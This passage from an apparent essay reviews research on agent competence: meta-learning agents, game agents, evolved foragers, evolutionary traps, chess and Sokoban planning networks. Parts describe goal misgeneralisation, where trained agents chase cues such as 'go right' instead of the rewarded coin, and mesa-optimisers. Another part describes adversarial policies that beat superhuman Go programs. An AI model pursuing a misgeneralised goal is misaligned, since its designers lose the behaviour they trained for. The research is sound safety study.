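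AdA therefore supports premise 3 but weakens premise 2, that stored responses can be enough. Training stored a way of experimenting and remembering the results, but AdA still had much to work out when it acted. This learning also depended on the network's design. Networks with attention, which lets them look back at particular earlier moments, adapted to these tasks, but an ordinary recurrent network did not.

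### Variety and length of training

AdA had roughly a hundredth as much experience as OpenAI Five, but on far more varied tasks. The two systems are too different for this comparison to show that variety matters more than length. The Adaptive Agents Team made a better comparison by training networks of the same size on two pools of tasks, one with 200 million and the other with 25 billion. The smaller pool combined only 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, so many of its tasks shared a world or a game. Agents trained on the larger pool did better on new tasks, especially on the ones that were hardest for them. Larger networks benefited more from the additional tasks, which suggests that they had been overfitting to the smaller pool by learning details that did not help on new tasks.

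Adding varied tasks at random is inefficient because most are too easy or too hard to learn from. The team kept selecting tasks at the edge of AdA's current ability, and agents trained this way did much better than agents given random tasks. The selected tasks became more complex as the agent improved, although the team had not programmed the selection method to increase complexity. The ranges used to train the robot hand also widened gradually, and in both cases the order of experience mattered as well as its amount.

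More training can do harm when the training environments stay the same. Feng and colleagues found that simulated walkers that kept a whole trained network could later fall behind on unfamiliar terrain. Longer initial training sometimes made this worse, and the difference was clearer after 300 practice runs than after 100. The researchers thought the agents had learned too much that was specific to the old obstacles and relied on it instead of exploring.

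Very long training has become easier. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) provides an open set of generated tasks in the style of XLand and a simpler agent based on the same principles as AdA. Its developers trained this agent for one trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA, and noted that training AdA for that long would not be feasible. Steps in different environments are not equivalent, though, so the agent did not necessarily learn ten times as much.

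### Agents that begin with a language model

Some newer agents start from a model already trained on human text and images, instead of from random weights. SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D games, started as a small version of Gemini, the company's general-purpose AI model. The SIMA Team trained it in ten virtual worlds, including seven commercial games (*SIMA 2*, 2025). Most of the game data came from recordings of people playing. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose results software could check. Like a human player, SIMA 2 sees the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse.

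The team withheld three games from all of this training and measured success rates on two of them: ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village, and Minecraft, in which the player gathers and crafts materials in a world made of blocks. SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, did so in only two. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up a nearby object, whereas SIMA 2 could find a campfire and use unfamiliar menus.

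People who knew other video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA completed about 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of sampled ASKA tasks on their first attempts. The team thought SIMA 2 was approaching this level but advised against a direct comparison. People often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly.

The team assessed the third game, The Gunk, only informally. Following a person's instructions, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes. It used on-screen prompts to work out how to operate a suction tool unlike anything in its training games.

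A game withheld from SIMA 2's training may still be familiar to its language model, Gemini. Minecraft is widely covered online, and the team expected SIMA 2 to use what Gemini knew about it. ASKA was a stricter test because it had been available only since June 2024. It still shared many activities with the training games, including gathering resources, building, fighting and using menus, so training on those activities can explain part of SIMA 2's success there.

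The language model, Gemini, also gave SIMA 2 general knowledge. When a user asked SIMA 2 to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there. Gemini had learned that ripe tomatoes are red from human material, not from playing games. But general knowledge was not enough for playing well. Without the game training, the small Gemini model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the training worlds and a larger one on 7.0%, while SIMA 2 came close to experienced human players on many of these tasks. SIMA 2 is therefore evidence that game practice and human knowledge work well together, but it is a poor test of whether an agent can be competent without general intelligence.

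The team also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. One copy of Gemini suggested tasks, another scored videos of the attempts, and the team retrained the agent on the scored experience. At first SIMA 2 succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds it succeeded on all of them. Its average score eventually exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game. Gemini produced these scores, so the results depend on how accurate its scoring is, although the team had checked it against human preferences.

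Unlike AdA's improvement, this one required changing the weights, as OpenAI Five's further training on each new version of Dota did. But after practising in generated city scenes, SIMA 2 also did better on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

SIMA 2 still had difficulty with combat, precise movements and long tasks that required many steps of reasoning. It also had a short memory, because looking back over a longer history would have made it too slow to act in real time.

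### Evolution without a reward

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute evolved simulated agents without human data, a language model or a reward. The agents live on a grid and need water, energy and biomass, the material from which the simulation makes new agents. An agent that collects enough can produce a copy of itself with small random changes to its weights, so agents that gather resources well tend to leave more copies. The largest populations exceeded 60,000, and most runs lasted two million steps unless the population died out first.

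Each agent had a small network with no memory and weights that stayed fixed for life, so it could react only to what it sensed at that moment. All agents could sense their own condition and the resources on their square. Some also had a compass, and others had both a compass and a view of the surrounding 7 × 7 squares.

The compass made a large difference in a world with sea on one side and a beach on the other. In a typical run without it, agents wandered onto the beach, failed to find their way back to the water and died. Their biomass stayed on the beach, so less and less remained in the sea, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run with a compass, some agents began making trips inland after about 150,000 steps, collecting the biomass and returning to the water. Within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach of biomass, and the population survived to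 the end of the run.

The layout of the land also mattered. Agents with a compass developed these trips in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, a strip of land with water on both sides. Around a lake, they did so in only two of four runs, and the other two populations died out. Bejjani and colleagues suggested that an agent on an island or an isthmus can always reach water by walking due east or due west, while no such rule works around a lake. If so, a stored response was enough where one fixed rule worked, but often failed where the right direction depended on the agent's position.

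In a world of open sea, agents that could see their surroundings moved less, ate more and supported larger populations than blind agents. They attacked other agents less often, but about 75% of their attacks were fatal.

World size was the other important feature. In the beach world, agents with a compass learned to make inland trips in every run on grids of 256 × 256 squares or more, but less reliably on smaller ones, where populations were also more likely to die out. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, told John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, that a larger population is less likely to "get wiped out by something pathological early on". A larger population also produces more mutations. The largest worlds started with 32,768 agents and the smallest with 128, so over the same number of steps, selection acted on far more experience in a large world. The benefit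 of size may therefore come partly from the amount of experience.

These simulations support premise 1 and show that useful behaviour can evolve without a reward specified by a designer. The designers still had a strong influence, because they chose the resources, the senses and the conditions for reproduction. Walsman said the aim was to learn what agents and environments need for particular behaviours to emerge, rather than to offer a new way of building AI in the near term.

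The results provide less evidence about premise 3, because the main experiments studied each population in the world where it evolved. That world did change as biomass accumulated on the beach, and some populations came to exploit this biomass. But they adapted through selection over many generations, while individuals whose inherited responses no longer worked died.

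## New situations, and how trained competence fails in them

A situation can be new to an agent in several ways, and stored responses work much better in some of these cases than in others. Suppose an agent learned to cross furnished rooms in a simulator. In each training episode, it started at one wall and earned a reward for reaching the exit. The exit always had a green lamp above it, and its door always opened with a push, but the floor ranged from rough carpet to polished wood. The agent's weights are now fixed.

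### Six kinds of novelty

| What is new | Example | What a stored response can do |
|---|---|---|
| An instance of a familiar kind | The usual furniture in a new arrangement | It usually works, if training included enough arrangements |
| The value of a familiar factor | A floor more slippery than polished wood | It may work just outside the range, where feedback can correct small errors, but becomes less reliable further out |
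| The combination of familiar parts | The agent has pushed crates aside and climbed steps, but now has to push a crate to a ledge and climb onto it | It works if the agent can deal with the parts one at a time, and tends to fail if they depend on each other |
| The link between a cue and the goal | The green lamp hangs over a cupboard | It takes the agent efficiently to the wrong place |
| A causal rule | The door opens only while something heavy is on a mat | It fails, unless training varied such rules and so taught the agent to experiment |
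| The goal | The agent should fetch a chair | It supplies useful skills, such as getting round a table, but nothing that directs them to the new goal |

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty. A slightly unusual combination may be easier to handle than a floor of wet ice, and a real situation can be new in several of these ways at once.

Researchers most often test the first kind. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which software generates as many levels as the researcher wants. With enough training levels and time, agents learned to play nearly perfectly on all levels from the same generator. The robot hand's designers prepared it for the second kind by widening its training ranges.

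The broken cue is harder for an agent to notice than a slippery floor. The agent can sense that something is wrong when it slides, but in the room with the misplaced lamp it recognises everything it sees, and all its skills still work.

### Cues that mislead animals

The ethologist Niko Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher would try to brood an artificial egg far larger than its own instead of a real one. Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, because it triggers an instinct more strongly than the natural object does. No oystercatcher had ever laid an egg too big to sit on, so a preference for larger eggs probably did no harm, and selection never set an upper limit on the size the birds preferred.

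Some Australian jewel beetles have a similar problem with beer bottles. The males fly a metre or two above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females. In September 1981, two entomologists in Western Australia saw males land on a discarded bottle and try to mate with it (Australian Geographic, *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*). Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the colour of the glass and the light reflected from its small bumps attracted the males. Ants attacked some of the beetles while they were on the bottles.

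Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, gave a general account of such mistakes. Animals often cannot directly detect what will help them survive or reproduce, so they rely on cues that used to go with it. When people suddenly change the environment, the cue may remain while the benefit disappears. Biologists call any decision that goes wrong in this way an evolutionary trap, or more specifically an ecological trap if the animal chooses a poor place to live.

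Newly hatched sea turtles crawl at night towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a natural beach this is usually over the sea, but on a developed one it may be over a hotel. Many aquatic insects find water by the polarised light it reflects. Some roads and buildings reflect polarised light more strongly than streams do, and *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes insects laying their eggs on these surfaces, where the eggs die. Animals also use cues to time their behaviour. Lake sturgeon use water temperature and the phase of the moon to decide when to spawn, and *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* links climate-related shifts in spawning to lower survival of the young.

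All these cases have the same cause. Suppose one turtle hatchling crawls towards light and another can somehow recognise water. On a dark beach both reach the sea, so selection doesn't favour the second. If recognising water takes longer, selection favours the first. The difference matters only after someone builds the hotel. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) point out that in the worst cases, animals prefer the option most harmful to them because it happens to produce the strongest cue.

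New conditions do not always trap animals. *Rapid environmental change in games* notes that some respond well to rapid change caused by humans, and the spiders that used light instead of gravity in orbit are a similar case. Animals can also learn to avoid a trap, but only if they survive the mistake and get another chance. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* explains that some traps involve a decision an animal makes only once in its life, so a hatchling that reaches the hotel car park has little opportunity to use what it has learned.

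### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of the level and has to get past lava and monsters to a coin, the only source of reward. In the original game, the coin is always at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

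In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a desire. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, just as "go to the sea" and "go to the light" once had the same result for turtles.

Success rates alone can hide this failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because a player running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

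Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned in place of "get the coin" by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time went through it and kept going, so its rule was closer to "move right" than to "go to the wall". Another part of the system, which estimated future reward during training, had learned a different substitute for the coin. It gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference to them.

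In another of their games, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, but only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it had.

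To distinguish such agents from ones that have lost their competence, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent moving through a small grid was heading for some goal rather than following an arbitrary rule. The probability was 0.9999 for an agent that went reliably to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point changed.

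Sometimes training does not determine which behaviour is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. A more intelligent agent would have had no better evidence, but it might have noticed the ambiguity and looked for more information. This kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, is therefore partly a fault in the training, and is weaker evidence of limited intelligence than it first appears.

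### How many exceptions training needs

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became much better at going for it, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them throughout the level. But in a maze where the reward was cheese, agents continued to rely on its usual location until it could appear anywhere in quite a large area.

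*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training mazes, and an agent scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it. An agent that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, while the best possible agent averages 1. Training is never perfect in practice, and if it can stop within 0.01 of the best score, it can produce the agent that always runs to the corner. That agent will then score 0 in mazes where the cheese is always somewhere else.

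In their experiments, agents trained on random levels learned the wrong goal in two of three tasks until about 10% of the levels were exceptions. In the third task, 1% was enough, and training for much longer helped slightly. This weakens the case that long experience alone can produce competence in new situations, because another million ordinary mazes contain no evidence against running to the corner.

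Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried to make better use of the exceptions by choosing training levels according to the agent's regret:

$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{agent}}$$

Here *V*<sub>best</sub> is the best policy's expected reward on a level, and *V*<sub>agent</sub> is the agent's. An agent that runs to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is elsewhere. A program that selects levels with high regret will therefore show the agent more and more levels where the cheese is not in the corner. In theory, an agent that keeps its worst regret close to the minimum cannot do badly on any mixture of levels the simulator can produce.

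The method helped a great deal but was not always reliable. In the corner task, every version worked when only 1% of the original levels were exceptions. The most advanced version worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception. But that version had an unrealistic advantage, because a separate algorithm solved each level to find the best possible reward. When the program had to estimate that reward from the agent's past scores, one version did worse on the keys and chests than ordinary random training. The agent seldom scored high on the exceptional levels by chance, so its past scores were a poor guide to the best possible reward there.

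It may also matter when an agent meets the exceptions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Most were trained in two stages, each with a different target, such as a red cross and then a black ring. The researchers then had the agents choose between pairs of objects, including some with shapes and colours they had never seen. The choices were surprisingly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score, fitted to some of an agent's choices, and these scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the other pairs.

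The agents kept preferences from the first stage after the second, and if both targets shared a feature, they learned less about the features that were new in the second. Retraining an agent after it has learned a misleading cue may therefore leave some of the old preference in place. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, whereas the agent of Langosco and colleagues had favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. It is hard to guess which cue an agent will rely on without testing that agent.

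### Superhuman Go programs and strange opponents

Go programs are a more troubling example because they can fail even when the rules and the goal stay the same. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

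The adversary did not play Go well, and even amateurs could beat it. Its main trick was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then capture the whole ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, but this gave only limited protection. A version that searched 4,096 steps per move, enough to play much better than any human, lost 95.7% of its games. With ten million steps, it still lost 72%. The search relies on a neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so KataGo can look a long way ahead and still evaluate those positions wrongly.

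These positions had the same pieces and rules as any other Go position, but KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and its style of play had apparently given it little reason to explore them. Whether a situation is familiar to an agent therefore depends on what happened in training, which is hard to judge from the pieces and rules. For the same reason, a high average win rate, like OpenAI Five's 99% against the public, cannot rule out a weakness that a determined opponent would find.

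Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three attempts at repair:

- **Practice on the dangerous positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small fraction of its training games from hand-written examples of the trick. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. Another adversary found a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.
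- **An arms race.** The researchers alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of its computing power, then beat it in 81% of games at a superhuman level of search.
- **A different kind of neural network.** They trained a new program on a transformer, the design behind most language models, and the ring trick worked on that too.

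In the arms race, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary. A smaller share of exceptions was enough in the mazes, though the two situations are not directly comparable. The repaired programs learned to deal with the rings they had met, but this did not carry over well to rings of a different size or with different stones inside. The variations look much alike to people, and a novice can defend against them once the trick is explained. Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was responsible, because a program that always faces an opponent with its own weaknesses gets little practice in correcting them.

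These results concern the KataGo networks of 2022 to 2024, and better training may still fix the problem. But they are strong evidence that superhuman skill can depend on judgements that work in almost all training situations and fail badly in situations only slightly different from them.

### A combination withheld from training

In the Go experiments, nobody could say exactly how far the fatal positions were from KataGo's training. The researchers had much more control over that distance in the grid world of *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*. Training tasks could include one or two of zombies, angels and the single-use blocks, but never all three. The agent could therefore learn that angels kill zombies and that a block can open a door, but it never had a reason to open a door to release angels on zombies.

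In the test, the agent had to use its only block to release the angels. It could instead waste the block on a zombie, or on the door of a second room, which held a cow that the agent could normally kill for a reward.

The imagined world reset before each of the agent's three simulated attempts, but the agent kept its memory, so it could use one attempt to improve the next. It rarely opened the angels' door in the first attempt. It settled on that door more and more often in the next two, and usually carried this choice over to the real attempt.

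The researchers then checked whether the imagined attempts had really caused the choice. They ran these attempts in an exact simulator and changed the reward that the agent received in them when an angel killed a zombie:

| Reward for each zombie killed by an angel | How often the agent opened the angels' door in the real attempt |
|---|---|
| 2 (the normal value) | 86% |
| 0 | 61% |
| −4 | 25% |

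What the agent experienced while "thinking" clearly affected what it did. The 61% does not necessarily reflect habit, because releasing the angels still protects the agent from the zombies even if it earns nothing directly. The 25% is harder to explain this way and may reflect a tendency already stored in the policy.

Thinking also helped more when the agent's predictions were more accurate. The agent chose the right door significantly more often when it thought in the exact simulator than in its own world model. Further tests traced most of the difference to the part of the model that predicted what would happen next.

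The setting was very limited, with a single test task and one withheld combination in a small grid. The researchers decided that the agent would think exactly three times before acting. It practised thinking in the exact simulator and used its own world model only for the test. The experiment shows that an agent can combine familiar parts in a new way by imagining the results, but it doesn't show how often this would work elsewhere.

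It also concerned only one of the six kinds of novelty. If angels had stopped killing zombies at test time, the world model would still have predicted that they did, and three imagined attempts would have favoured the wrong door with growing consistency. Planning can also fail when a cue stops being reliable. The CoinRun system's estimates of future reward were highest beside the wall, so an agent that used them to plan would have headed for the wall. Agents that set themselves intermediate targets have a related weakness, because they can favour targets that are invalid or out of reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes training a separate check that can reject such targets.

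### How far wider training goes

People fail in these ways too. *The evolution of personality disorders* points out that the craving for fat and carbohydrates that once led people to game and fruit now leads them to fast food and pastries. *Evolution of the polycrisis* puts overeating sugar in the same category as seabirds mistaking plastic for food. If humans have general intelligence and still fall into evolutionary traps, then falling into one does not prove that an agent lacks general intelligence.

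Sugar misleads people too, but unlike the beetle, they can discover that it is harming them, tell others and change what they buy. General intelligence does not remove the craving, and people often give in to it. But it lets a person learn from a doctor's explanation to eat less sugar, whereas selection would take many generations to change the response to it. A Go novice can likewise learn about rings from a short conversation.

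A stronger reply is that wider training removes many of the failures, and that it may require less variety than one might expect. Suppose the exit in the training rooms has 20 incidental features, such as the green lamp, each either present or absent. These features can combine in about a million ways, but the designers may not need to include every combination. Twenty kinds of exceptional room, each with one feature in the wrong place, might be enough to show that none of the features is essential.

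Training can also cover combinations of parts, though these are more demanding. A world with 100 kinds of object has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. DeepMind's AdA had 25 billion training tasks, enough to include each group of three more than 100,000 times. The Obelisk Team deliberately withheld its combination from training, and acknowledged that a typical agent could otherwise have learned the right response quickly.

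The main difficulty is knowing what to vary. Designers can move the lamp only if they realise the agent may rely on it. Choosing levels by regret helps only if the simulator can produce levels that expose the agent's failures, and if the reward is correct in those unusual cases. No amount of variation among Australian beetles and bushes would have prepared the males for glass bottles. The Go programs show that an agent can still fail when the simulator contains everything relevant, because training may seldom reach the situations an opponent will choose.

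Wider training can also prepare an agent for some new causal rules, though the agent may then have to store a routine instead of a single action. If half the doors in training open with a push and half with a pull, and they all look alike, no single action always works. But the agent can store the routine "push, and if that fails, pull", which opens every door of either type. At the door that opens only while something heavy is on the mat, the agent will push, then pull, and then have nothing else to try.

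## Whether broad competence requires planning or a model of the world

The agent at the door with the mat had no stored action left to try. It could have got through by predicting that a heavy chair on the mat would free the door, and then fetching one. Premise 2 of the argument is that stored responses can be enough, which would be false if broad competence required either planning or a world model. An agent can have a world model without planning, because it could contain the information needed to predict the effects of its actions but never use that information to compare actions.

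### Working out the answers in advance

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, contrasted two ways of arriving at a good action. In direct optimisation, an agent searches for the best action at the moment of choice. Millidge took his formulas from statistics, and a reader objected that they did not look much like planning. The reader proposed something close to this:

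$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; J(s, a)$$

Here *s* is the situation, *A* is the set of actions or plans the agent can consider, and *J* measures how well each would turn out. The agent chooses the one with the highest *J*, then repeats the calculation in the next situation.

In amortised optimisation, training builds a function that goes straight from situations to answers:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,\,a^*) \sim D}\big[\, L(a^*, f_\phi(s)) \,\big]$$

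*D* is a collection of situations *s*, each paired with a good answer *a*\*. The function *f* is usually a neural network with weights φ, and *L* is a penalty for giving a different answer. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average penalty. After that, the agent only has to calculate *f*(*s*). This is called "amortised" because the computation spent on training is spread over all the later uses.

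Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of a list of correct answers, but it still usually produces an amortised policy, such as OpenAI Five. A spider's web-building is similar, but it comes from natural selection instead of training.

Direct optimisation needs little preparation but a lot of computation for each decision. A chess program that searches can start with little more than the rules, but a position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering about 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. An amortised player needs millions of games for training but then chooses each move with a small, fixed amount of calculation.

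With enough time, a search can find an action unlike anything the agent has done before, whereas an amortised policy depends on how far its network generalises from the training data. But search becomes much harder when outcomes are random, when the agent can't see everything relevant or when its range of actions is continuous. Small prediction errors also grow quickly over a long plan, so practical planners usually replan after every step.

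Many systems combine learned habits with planning. AlphaGo used trained networks to suggest promising moves and evaluate positions, which greatly reduced how much it had to search. Millidge thought people also combine them, relying mostly on habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, but able to plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

### Grandmaster chess without explicit search

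Chess is a demanding test for stored responses, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that does use search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained transformers, the largest with about 270 million weights, to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates.

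The network estimates the chance of winning for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. The largest version reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs there, its rating was 2,299. The researchers also held a tournament between different systems and gave them 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right.

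| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
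| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The network had learned something that worked in new positions, since memorised positions cannot account for its performance. About 15% of the positions in one test set also appeared in training, but these were mostly openings. For the puzzles, the figure was only 1.3%.

Search still made a large difference. By the usual rating formula, Stockfish's 412-point lead means it should score about 91% against the largest transformer. AlphaZero and Leela also played much better with search than their policy networks did alone. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that they could train a network to approximate Stockfish's evaluations well, but not to match them completely.

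The network also couldn't fully apply the rules of chess, because its input described the current position but hardly anything about how the game had reached it. A game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, so a player who is winning needs to remember earlier positions, and the researchers had to add a workaround. A mouse with no memory of its shelter would similarly lack information it needed from the past.

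This is impressive evidence for stored responses, but it has two weaknesses as support for premise 2. The first is that the stored answers came from search. One copy of Stockfish would have needed about 8,864 days to produce the training data, long enough to choose roughly 510 million moves at the same setting, at about 1.5 seconds each. The experiment shows that a network can store much of what a planner has worked out, but not that competence can arise without a planner.

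The second weakness is that the network does compare actions by their predicted chance of winning. This is a very shallow form of planning, because the program never lays out the moves that would follow. But it is hard to know from the outside how the network calculates each estimate.

### Look-ahead that nobody programmed

A network without a built-in search procedure may still have learned to look ahead. Millidge considered this possible in 2022 but expected powerful search to be difficult for current networks, because they pass information through a fixed number of layers and cannot keep exploring new branches. Some readers thought this was too confident, since nobody knows what such a large network can implement.

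In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the policy network of the chess engine Leela for signs of look-ahead. They ran the network without its usual search procedure, leaving 15 layers that turn a position into a probability for each legal move. The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so they could examine where it stored information about a future move.

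"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" sought positions in which a good player would have to look ahead. It kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing those that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it. After the pawn takes it, White gives checkmate with a rook. The knight move looks bad unless the player has seen the rook move.

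The researchers tested whether the network used information about White's second move in choosing the first:

1. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network.
2. They ran the network on the original position, but replaced the internal values for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position.
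3. They measured how much less likely the network became to choose the correct first move.

Interfering with the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, the average effect was enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For each puzzle, the researchers also found the largest effect from any other square, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they had altered. On average, this effect was enough to reduce the probability only from 50% to about 37%.

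They also found that one part of the network often carried information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in this connection to zero could reduce the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. The network calculates about 1.5 million such numbers for each position. Other parts followed the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, and seemed to help work out what a piece could do from its future square.

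Finally, a simple program that read some of the network's internal values predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that the network used information about the second move to choose its first move. The prediction accuracy alone would show only that the information was present.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that made look-ahead likely, so their results are weak evidence of how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. They did not test whether the network compared several sequences of moves, and comparing sequences would be closer to planning than following a single one.

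Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that a chess network considers more than one sequence of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it did this varied a great deal with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that habits of judgement the network learned in training can override its look-ahead, so a network that can look ahead may still choose a move on other grounds.

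Another example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward alone. Its designers had given it a memory but no world model or search procedure.

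The researchers trained simple probes to predict, from the agent's internal values for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a route before the agent moved. As the agent kept processing the puzzle, the route became longer and more accurate, and unworkable parts dropped out. When the researchers added values that the probes associated with a different route, the agent often followed that one instead. This suggests that the plan influenced what the agent did, as in the grid world, where changing the imagined rewards changed the agent's real choice.

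Training with no planning procedure can therefore produce planning. This makes the chess transformer a weaker example of stored responses, since nobody has ruled out that it looks ahead in a similar way. But Leela and the Sokoban agent, like the Go programs, each plan only within one game.

### When training should favour search

Whether training produces search or a collection of rules of thumb probably depends on the task and the network. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) called a trained system a "mesa-optimiser" if it itself searches for options that score well on some objective. They expected such systems to be more likely when the environments are varied, because search can find answers that the system did not learn individually in training.

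They illustrated this with a simple model. Suppose training can make a fixed number of improvements, *P*, to a policy that has to handle *N* kinds of environment. It can spend *x* of them on a search procedure that helps everywhere, and divide the rest among responses that each help in only one kind. The benefit in each environment is then

$$f(x) + \frac{P - x}{N}$$

where *f*(*x*) is what the search procedure contributes. To take an invented case, let *P* be 100 and *f*(*x*) be the square root of *x*. With two kinds of environment, the best choice is to spend 1 improvement on search and 99 on separate responses. With ten kinds, it is best to spend 25 on search, and with twenty, all 100. The exact numbers depend on the square root, but the general point is that separate responses become a worse investment as the environments multiply.

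Hubinger and colleagues also expected a preference for compact policies to favour search, since a short procedure can replace a long list of answers. The network has to be large enough to contain the procedure, and training has to be able to reach it through small improvements. Memory helps, because it lets the system continue a calculation from one step to the next. A penalty on the time taken to act would favour rules of thumb instead. Giving the system a search procedure from the start would also discourage learned search, because the network would have less need to learn its own.

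The examples fit these expectations reasonably well. Chess and Sokoban have an enormous variety of positions, and the networks that play them are large or have memory. Bejjani and colleagues' evolved foragers had small networks, no memory and, on the island, a fixed rule that always led back to water. The comparison doesn't test the theory, because these systems differ in too many other ways.

If the theory is right, it is a problem for the argument. An agent needs varied training to be competent in new situations, but that variety should also make the agent rely on search instead of stored responses.

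### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

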